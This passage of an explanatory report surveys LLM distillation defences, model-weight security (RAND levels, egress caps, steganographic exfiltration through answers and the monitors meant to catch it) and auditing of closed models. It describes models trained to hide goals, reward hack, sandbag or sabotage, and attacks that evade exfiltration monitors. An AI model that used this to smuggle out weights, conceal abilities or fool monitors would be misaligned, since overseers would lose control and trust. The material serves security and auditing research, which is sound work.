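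Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, most of them by MiniMax, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at one stage of its training. The two companies could therefore have collected enough to improve their models substantially.

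Under the same assumption, DeepSeek got only about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens from Claude, less than a fifth of the Olmo 3 dataset. This fits poorly with the idea that Claude was the core of DeepSeek's development. American models in general could still have been the core, since DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, according to Anthropic, and a grade can be valuable even if it is only a few tokens long.

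Interconnects calls the quantity of data "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse, so collecting the data is only part of the work. Anthropic's best evidence that the data was useful is that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently wanted the newest model's answers, but the switch doesn't show how much its own model improved. Measuring that would require training the same student with and without the distilled data, which only the company that built the student could easily do.

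In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose lasting restrictions. That seems reasonable for laws, but providers have less reason to wait. They lose little by making large-scale copying harder, as long as this doesn't burden their ordinary customers too much.

### What the new protections cost

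Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large reductions in the autumn of 2026, though they measured different things. Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise statement that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own simulated attacks, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

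Both companies measured their own defences, and each measurement is limited. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, so its figure leaves out any distiller who avoids detection completely. OpenAI's percentage depends on how good its testers' attacks were.

A distiller may also still have plenty of data after a large fall in volume. If a campaign that would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens lost 90 to 99 per cent of them, it would still have between 1.5 and 40 billion. The upper figure is twice the size of the Olmo 3 dataset. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's percentage refers to more recent campaigns, but it shows why reductions of 90 and 99 per cent could have very different effects.

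These defences can harm legitimate users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate traffic. But a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may have to pay for it without getting an answer. If the rate applies to individual requests, a company that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked.

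Developers who build agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, also lose information. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see what an agent is doing. The written reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that something has gone wrong, and without it an agent may do more damage before anyone stops it. OpenAI's API now drops a model's earlier reasoning if a developer edits the part of the conversation before it. This can hinder developers who edit a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten it.

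As another defence, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter" their answers to anyone they suspect of distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas a customer whose request is blocked at least knows about it.

### What independent tests found

Academic researchers have proposed many defences, but have usually tested each one on different models and against different attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks and ten defences under the same conditions. The attacker could see only text. The defences had four different aims:

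| Aim | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the attack | Looks for suspicious patterns in the questions | MMD, PRADA, SEAT |
| Make the answers poor training data | Changes the answers | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting |
| Mark the answers | Hides a signal that a student will inherit | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity |
| Recognise a copy | Questions a suspect model after its training | DuFFin |

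No attack or defence was best overall in the comparison. A defence that worked against one attack could be much less effective against another. The ranking of the attacks also depended on whether the team measured the student's performance on tasks (accuracy) or its agreement with the teacher (fidelity).

Hidden signals were somewhat harder to remove than one might expect. An attacker can try rewording the answers before training on them, which the team tested with automatic paraphrasing and translation into French and back. Rewording could weaken the signal, but it could also make the answers worse training data, leaving the student less capable and less like its teacher. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a good copy and one that is hard to trace. A signal can help the developer prove that someone copied the model, but it doesn't prevent the copying.

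Most of these experiments used 1,000 questions and the largest used 10,000, whereas Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the reported campaigns. The teachers were open models with about 70 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that a defence can look strong in one test and weak in another, but much weaker evidence of how the ten defences would perform against a large company.

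*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic flaw in how researchers test these defences. Most tests measure the student immediately after distillation, but a real competitor would probably then train it with reinforcement learning. When the team did this, some defences that had seemed effective failed. The student needed only a rough idea of how to reason, and could then improve by practising.

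They also found that distillers may not need the hidden reasoning. They improved their student models' reasoning using data that existing closed models readily provide, and the gains matched those from more sophisticated attacks that extract the complete hidden text. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that exact reasoning makes better training data than summaries. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. Exact reasoning could give student models an early advantage that disappears with more reinforcement learning. If so, hiding the reasoning makes copying more expensive, because the distiller has to pay for extra training, but it doesn't prevent a well-funded company from catching up. The two teams also used different tasks,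 and exact reasoning might remain valuable for long security tasks, where reinforcement learning is slow and success is hard to check.

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences might work better if they acted on a whole batch of answers rather than on each answer separately. Diao and colleagues have designed a defence that does something similar against distillers who spread their questions over many accounts, which makes each account look normal. In OpenAI's July figures, for example, the suspicious users sent an average of only four prompts each over two days.

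A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and normally draws new ones for every request. Under this defence, the random numbers depend on the meaning of the question and on how many similar questions the account has already asked. A customer with one account notices no difference, because each answer has the same probability as it would without the defence, and repeated questions still get independent answers. But if a distiller uses 50 accounts to each ask a similar question for the first time, all the answers are based on the same random numbers, so the distiller pays for 50 answers and learns little more than from one.

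The benefit is easiest to calculate in a simplified version without any questions, where each account just asks for another sample. Suppose a distiller has *K* accounts and collects *T* samples from each. The gap between how well the student does on its training data and how well it does on new data normally shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

With the defence, every account gets the same *T* samples, so the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*. If the distiller has 50 accounts with 1,000 samples each, it gets 1,000 different samples instead of 50,000, and the gap is about seven times larger. In experiments with real mathematics and programming questions, the defence also made the students noticeably worse.

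The protection is strongest when a distiller asks many similar questions, as Anthropic says the companies in its February report did. Someone who asks a wide variety of questions would get different random numbers for most of them and lose much less. A distiller could also collect more from each account, but would either risk detection or have to spread the work over a longer period, by which time the teacher might no longer be worth copying.

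## Secret weights as a security measure

Distilling a model requires collecting millions of its answers and training a new model on them. Someone who steals the weights file immediately has an exact copy of the original. Developers protect that file mainly by keeping it secret, and cryptographers have an old rule about which secrets are safe to rely on.

### Could weights serve as a key?

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". A bank can publish its encryption method, for example, because an attacker still can't read anything without the key. For a closed model, the architecture and serving software would be the system, and the weights would have to serve as the key.

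Secret weights are badly suited to use as a security measure. A typical encryption key is 128 bits long, while a trillion parameters at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. The key is small enough to stay inside a single chip that does the encryption and never releases the key. Weights have to be stored in the memory of many accelerators, which read them again for every token. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public APIs and servers run by another organisation. It recommends developing a device that would guard weights much as existing chips guard keys.

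A stolen cryptographic key is easy to replace, because its owner can generate a new one and the old key won't unlock anything the new one protects. A developer whose model weights are stolen would have to train a new model, and the stolen copy would still work as well as before. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Weights are more like the contents of a safe than its combination. Developers encrypt the stored weight file with separate keys, and under Kerckhoffs's principle the file should stay safe even if an attacker knows exactly how the servers work.

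Secrecy can still help. Under the principle, security shouldn't depend on a secret design, but the design doesn't have to be published. An attacker who has to work it out first loses time and may give themselves away. RAND's recommendations for resisting state hackers include keeping sensitive details of the security system confidential, as one measure among many. RAND also recommends several independent layers of security. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of four layers, and those chances were independent, only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. A secret design adds little protection if the employee who can open the other layers also knows the design.

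### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's filters or monitoring. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which is tiny compared with the cost of training one. The thief would also need the architecture, but RAND thought the thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

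Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on anything, including examples that teach it to stop refusing requests. A provider that sells fine-tuning, by contrast, can inspect a customer's examples and reject them.

Anyone who has the weights can also compute the model's activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then try those prompts on the developer's live service, which still runs the same weights. A customer without the weights can search for such prompts only by trial and error.

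The most valuable model to steal may be one that a company uses only internally. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. Its best models would be worth more for the research they do inside the company than for anything the company could sell, so whoever stole one would gain an automated research workforce. The draft also classes a misaligned model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider threat, though this version includes no measures specifically against this.

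### Design knowledge is harder to keep

RAND's 2024 report focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than architecture. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), takes up the harder problem of protecting the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance. Insights have no natural "size defense", as the report puts it, because many of them are tiny. Experts at the team's workshop said that the main idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

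Someone who steals a model's weights gets one finished model, but someone who steals a training method can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have made their later models more usable. But they would have needed chips, data and engineers to use it, while someone who steals weights only has to run them.

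Design knowledge also spreads without theft. Employees accidentally reveal details in conference talks and casual conversation, and rivals may have the same idea independently. Some ideas are visible in the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons before it answers, its rivals know such models are possible.

Several thefts of technical secrets have been documented, although most did not involve AI models. RAND's 2024 report describes Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing to reach the trade secrets of leading American companies, including Google. It also cites the hacking group Lapsus$'s theft of Microsoft source code, which Microsoft confirmed in 2022. An example closer to AI models appears in the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*. It says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about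 its technology. An intruder can learn a great deal from engineers' messages without access to the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This is awkward for researchers, who often combine ideas from different areas. For the highest level of protection, the team lists a ban on remote work, on-site living quarters and limits on travel. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be very costly, but disagreed about whether the benefit would justify the cost. A developer can therefore expect to keep its weights secret for longer than its methods, and a rival who has learned the methods could build something comparable without the weights.

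### How size helps the defender

The size that makes weights a poor key also makes them slow to steal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, and the only way out of the data centre is a channel capped at one megabyte per second. Copying the model out would take

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}}=10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

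A one-megabyte design document would leave through the same channel in a second. The time needed to copy the weights gives the security team a chance to notice, but a thief who rounded them to four bits each would need only half as long. The cap also has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. If 10,000 servers each had their own allowance of one megabyte per second and an attacker controlled them all, the attacker could copy the whole model in 100 seconds.

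Anthropic announced a version of this defence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that it could detect and block unusual traffic. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits enough over time to make theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. The controls are among more than 100 measures, one of which requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

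The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful as a defence and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Both views could be right about different systems, since a laboratory that uses a model only for its own research may need to send out very little, but a public service has to send out everything its customers ask for.

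The draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes that laboratories keep their most sensitive weights on isolated networks, each inside a single building, with hardware that physically caps outgoing data. The cap would work even if nobody noticed an attempt to steal the weights. The draft suggests staying below the cap by deleting a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the network. Anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Developers that spread one training run over several sites might have to change their methods or stop splitting runs, which the draft lists as an open question.

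### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public service has to send out answers, and an attacker who controls the server could hide stolen data in them, a technique called steganography. If "cold" and "chilly" would both fit a sentence, the server could write "cold" to send a 0 and "chilly" to send a 1. A customer working with the attacker would then read off the bits. If a service sent out a terabyte of text a day and every byte carried a full byte of stolen data, the attacker could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day.

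*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking a model's answers on a second, trusted server. A server chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the seed, the trusted server can compute which token an honest server would have chosen at each position. The check takes less server time than generating the answer because the trusted server can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

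The two servers don't always agree, even when both are honest. Small rounding differences can tip the balance when two tokens are almost tied, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches. If it would accept any of *A* tokens at some position, that position can carry at most

$$\log_2 A$$

hidden bits, which is zero when it accepts one token and one bit when it accepts two. In the team's experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2 per cent of tokens. If each of those had two acceptable options, an attacker could send about 0.02 bits per token on average.

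For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, the checks limit smuggled data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. The one-day theft would then take more than 200 days, by which time the model might be out of date. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested Rinberg and colleagues' rule by raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. Across 250 responses, the alarm went off for at least 98 per cent of honest streams on every model, and it missed one of the two attacks completely. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this tested only one way to use their rule. It still shows that a small error rate per token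 becomes a large one when the checking never stops.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine evidence across whole responses instead. Their monitor starts with a score of 1. It raises the score when a response contains mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain, lowers it when a response doesn't, and triggers an alarm if the score reaches 200. If future honest traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate the monitor, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. None of the honest streams in the experiment triggered an alarm.

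How well it catches attackers depends on whether they know the seed. Attackers without the seed can't tell where honest mismatches would fall, but those who have it can confine their changes to near-ties, where mismatches can pass as honest. The table shows the fastest attack using the seed that the team tried.

| Model | Responses before the alarm, attacker without the seed (median) | Hidden bits per token, attacker with the seed | Attacks with the seed caught within 250 responses |
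|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The second attack mostly succeeded on two models, both mixtures of experts. Honest servers running these models disagreed more often, even where there was no near-tie, which made the attack harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. The team suspects that a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, but four models are too few to be sure.

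At 0.03 bits per token, smuggling out a trillion-byte model would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, but a 128-bit key would take only about 4,200 tokens, or 3,000 words. Checking the answers therefore protects weights far better than it protects the keys that encrypt them, or any other short secret on the server.

### RAND's five levels

Most current discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale ranks systems by the attackers they could probably withstand, and the report suggests measures for each level.

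| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. This disagreement would make a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 hard to verify.

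### Which levels have developers reached?

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. A developer that did so would not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, counts twelve developers that have published rules for managing serious risks. These rules give some indication of what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2025 that it had put its ASL-3 security standard into effect. ASL-3 is aimed at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, and sounds similar to SL3, but it is weaker against some of the people best placed to steal the weights because it excludes some insiders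 whom SL3 covers. Anthropic originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" and later widened the exclusion.

Work on SL5 is still at the planning stage. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls, and assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

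Several of the requirements depend on things developers can't simply buy. The draft requires accelerators that protect the weights even when the host computer is compromised, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of that protection, and commercial accelerators aren't designed to resist physical attacks. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

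*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because each extra layer costs much more than the last while the benefit goes mostly to the rest of society, so a company that considers only its own interests will stop too early. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme in the United States to reach SL5. The economic argument is convincing for SL5 but much weaker for keeping weights off laptops, which costs a company little and protects its own investment.

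### Leaks so far

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked. There is no public record of anyone copying a closed frontier model's weights from its developer's servers. This is weak evidence that the servers are secure, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce the theft.

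The most serious recent incident may not have involved the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. This was the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a limited release of the model. Anthropic could still cut the group off, but while the access lasted, the group had the capability that the restrictions were meant to keep from them, and even perfectly secret weights would not have prevented this.

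## What outsiders can learn about how a closed model works

The measures that protect a model's weights from theft also keep out researchers and auditors who want to know whether the model is safe. They get more than black-box access only if the developer grants it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which testing methods need which kind of access.

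| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Test questions, and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour | Queries |
| Automated searches for such prompts, guided by token probabilities | Log-probabilities |
| Faster searches, guided by gradients | Gradients |
| Reading or altering the model's internal calculation | Weights and activations |
| Training the model on new examples to see what it can do | Fine-tuning |
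| Tracing a fault to the training data or a design decision | The developer's data, code and documents |

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use every method in the table except the last, which needs what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Such access has helped auditors find problems, such as child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

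### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess where to look, and their usual tests miss many backdoors and unusual prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A finite set of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are none. Some white-box audits have the same limit. If a supplier could obfuscate a model strongly enough, even an inspector with all the weights couldn't rule out a backdoor.

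They also argue that black-box access doesn't let auditors test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer can fix this without releasing any weights, by letting auditors query the model with its filters switched off.

They also argue that behavioural tests can mislead. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can train the model to pass those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match the real causes.

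White-box access can overcome some of the limits of querying a model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Queries can only produce examples of even-handed answers. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence than a list of good answers, because it would suggest that the model has little basis for treating the two groups differently. A more sophisticated classifier might still succeed, however.

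The argument that auditors need more than black-box access seems strongest for fine-tuning. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses all dangerous requests may therefore still be able to fulfill them, and an auditor who can't fine-tune the model has no reliable way to find out.

One reply is that models harm people through their behaviour. An applicant denied a loan because of their religion has suffered discrimination whatever the activations look like. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits partly on these grounds. It argues that the results of these audits reflect how a system would behave in practice, and that the same test works on any architecture. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors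 need more. The reply also depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use, and an auditor looking for deception can't assume that.

Another reply is that white-box tools aren't yet good enough to justify the risk of giving access. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody had scaled up a thorough analysis to large models. In 2024 it was hard to say how much these limits mattered, but researchers have since tested this by planting flaws in models and comparing how well auditors find them with different tools.

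### A model with a hidden goal

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and hide it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

People can't play such a game twice, because after the first attempt they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to replay it, and describes them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which are meant to make its activations readable. In one run, an agent found signs in the tools' output that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the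 model.

A single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick to its first idea, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning.

This is good evidence that queries weren't enough for that model. It is weaker evidence for releasing weights, since a download wouldn't have included the training data. Anthropic also developed and tested its agents on the same game, and the result concerns one model with one planted flaw.

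### Where prompting did better

Later experiments on more models were less favourable to white-box tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. Another language model then had to guess the secret.

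The best methods needed only queries. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. In another version, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at finding the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse at finding the secret word.

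White-box tools also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. They also corrected an earlier draft in which they had trained some of the models on too narrow a dataset. That training left traces of the secret throughout the activations, which made white-box tools seem unrealistically effective.

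AuditBench is the broadest of these comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and invented citations. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about what was wrong.

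| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 51.6% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

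Most of the improvement came from the helper model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

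White-box tools helped with some models but not others. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled "features", raised this to 8 because it showed features related to AI governance, which gave the investigator a subject to ask about. Prefilling with a helper model raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped reveal this, but when the investigator made the model write the user's turns, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

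Some of these failures may be the investigator's fault, and a more capable one might have got more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheated on programming tests. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

These experiments count prefilling and text completion as black-box because neither requires access to the model's activations. But an ordinary chat window offers neither, and Cywiński and colleagues describe continuing the user's turn as non-standard. Their results are encouraging for an auditor whose interface accepts raw text, but a member of the public has access closer to what the first row of the table describes.

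### What a white-box tool can add

A white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this from a real advantage. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned a false explanation, and some learned none. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

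They also proved a limit on what any tool can contribute. Suppose the auditor has the model's past decisions *D* and its explanation *V*, and wants to predict its decision *Y* on a new input *X*. If *W* is the output of a white-box tool, the best achievable accuracy can improve by at most

$$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

*I* measures how much the tool adds to what the auditor already knows about the decision. If the model's explanation of its rule is accurate, the tool can add little. An *I* of 0.02, for example, allows an improvement of at most 10 percentage points.

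The experiment matched this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave a false explanation or none, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think gradients helped because they track which facts would change the decision. The other tools mostly picked up which facts were in the input.

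Whether white-box methods help also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on models with planted biases. All three white-box methods helped uncover racial bias, but one of them, steering (altering activations to change behaviour), made the auditor less successful at uncovering age bias.

### Models that conceal an ability

The planted behaviours in AuditBench show up somewhere in what the model writes. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability by underperforming, is harder for an auditor to detect and could make a dangerous model look safe.

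*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The other team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

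Queries failed to expose the sandbagging models because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like genuine errors. Classifiers trained on the activations did better, correctly indicating deception in one model. But the first team had also given some models harmless odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these caused false alarms.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They raised their score to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing. However, training on a single correct example of the task brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so a rise in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That distinction may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, and a developer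 could offer this kind of training through an interface without releasing the weights.

Taylor and colleagues caution that they had one team of auditors and very few models, and that deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than accidental sandbagging. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a test at Anthropic in which auditors did much better. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and accused neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result gives little evidence about models that are.

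Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper. Good prompting finds many hidden behaviours, often more than today's white-box tools do. Queries are least reliable when a model is hiding an ability, and in that case the most useful extra access was permission to train the model.

### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't inspect a closed model's internals often study an open model instead, and the results sometimes carry over. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who used gradients to find prompts that worked on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

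Anyone can check whether an attack transfers to a closed model by submitting the prompt. But if a researcher finds a feature inside Gemma that causes it to refuse requests, they can't look for the same feature in a closed model without access to its activations. To infer that the closed model has the feature too, they need some general reason to think that different models work alike.

The best-known candidate is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one handles images and another text, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

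Researchers can compare two models by running the same sentences through both and checking whether sentences whose activations lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the models may have different widths and their units come in no particular order. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that image and language models agreed in this way about which items were close together, generally more so as the models became larger, but that agreement fell substantially under stricter tests of how far apart the items were.

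Part of the similarity may be accidental. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the follow-up paper's objection that larger models offer more possible correlations, so more of them will match by chance.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a more serious reason for doubt. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern of relationships. Trained models averaged 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the shared design, and training makes models less alike. The similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

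If that is right, a finding about how an open model reads a sentence is more likely to hold for a closed model than a finding about how the open model decides what to do. Auditors mostly want to know how a model decides. The owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues is another reason for caution, because hidden traits mostly failed to pass between models with different starting weights.

Some findings about one model also apply to others. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used a shared catalogue of features to examine a Mistral model and a Qwen model that were not used to build it. The researchers had given each model hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. With a few hundred transcripts per model, they found internal signs of these aims, and suppressing these signs stopped the promotion. But they needed activations from the model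 they were auditing, so a catalogue like this could save a lot of work for an auditor with restricted access to a closed model's internals but would not help someone who sees only text.

### Checking which model is answering

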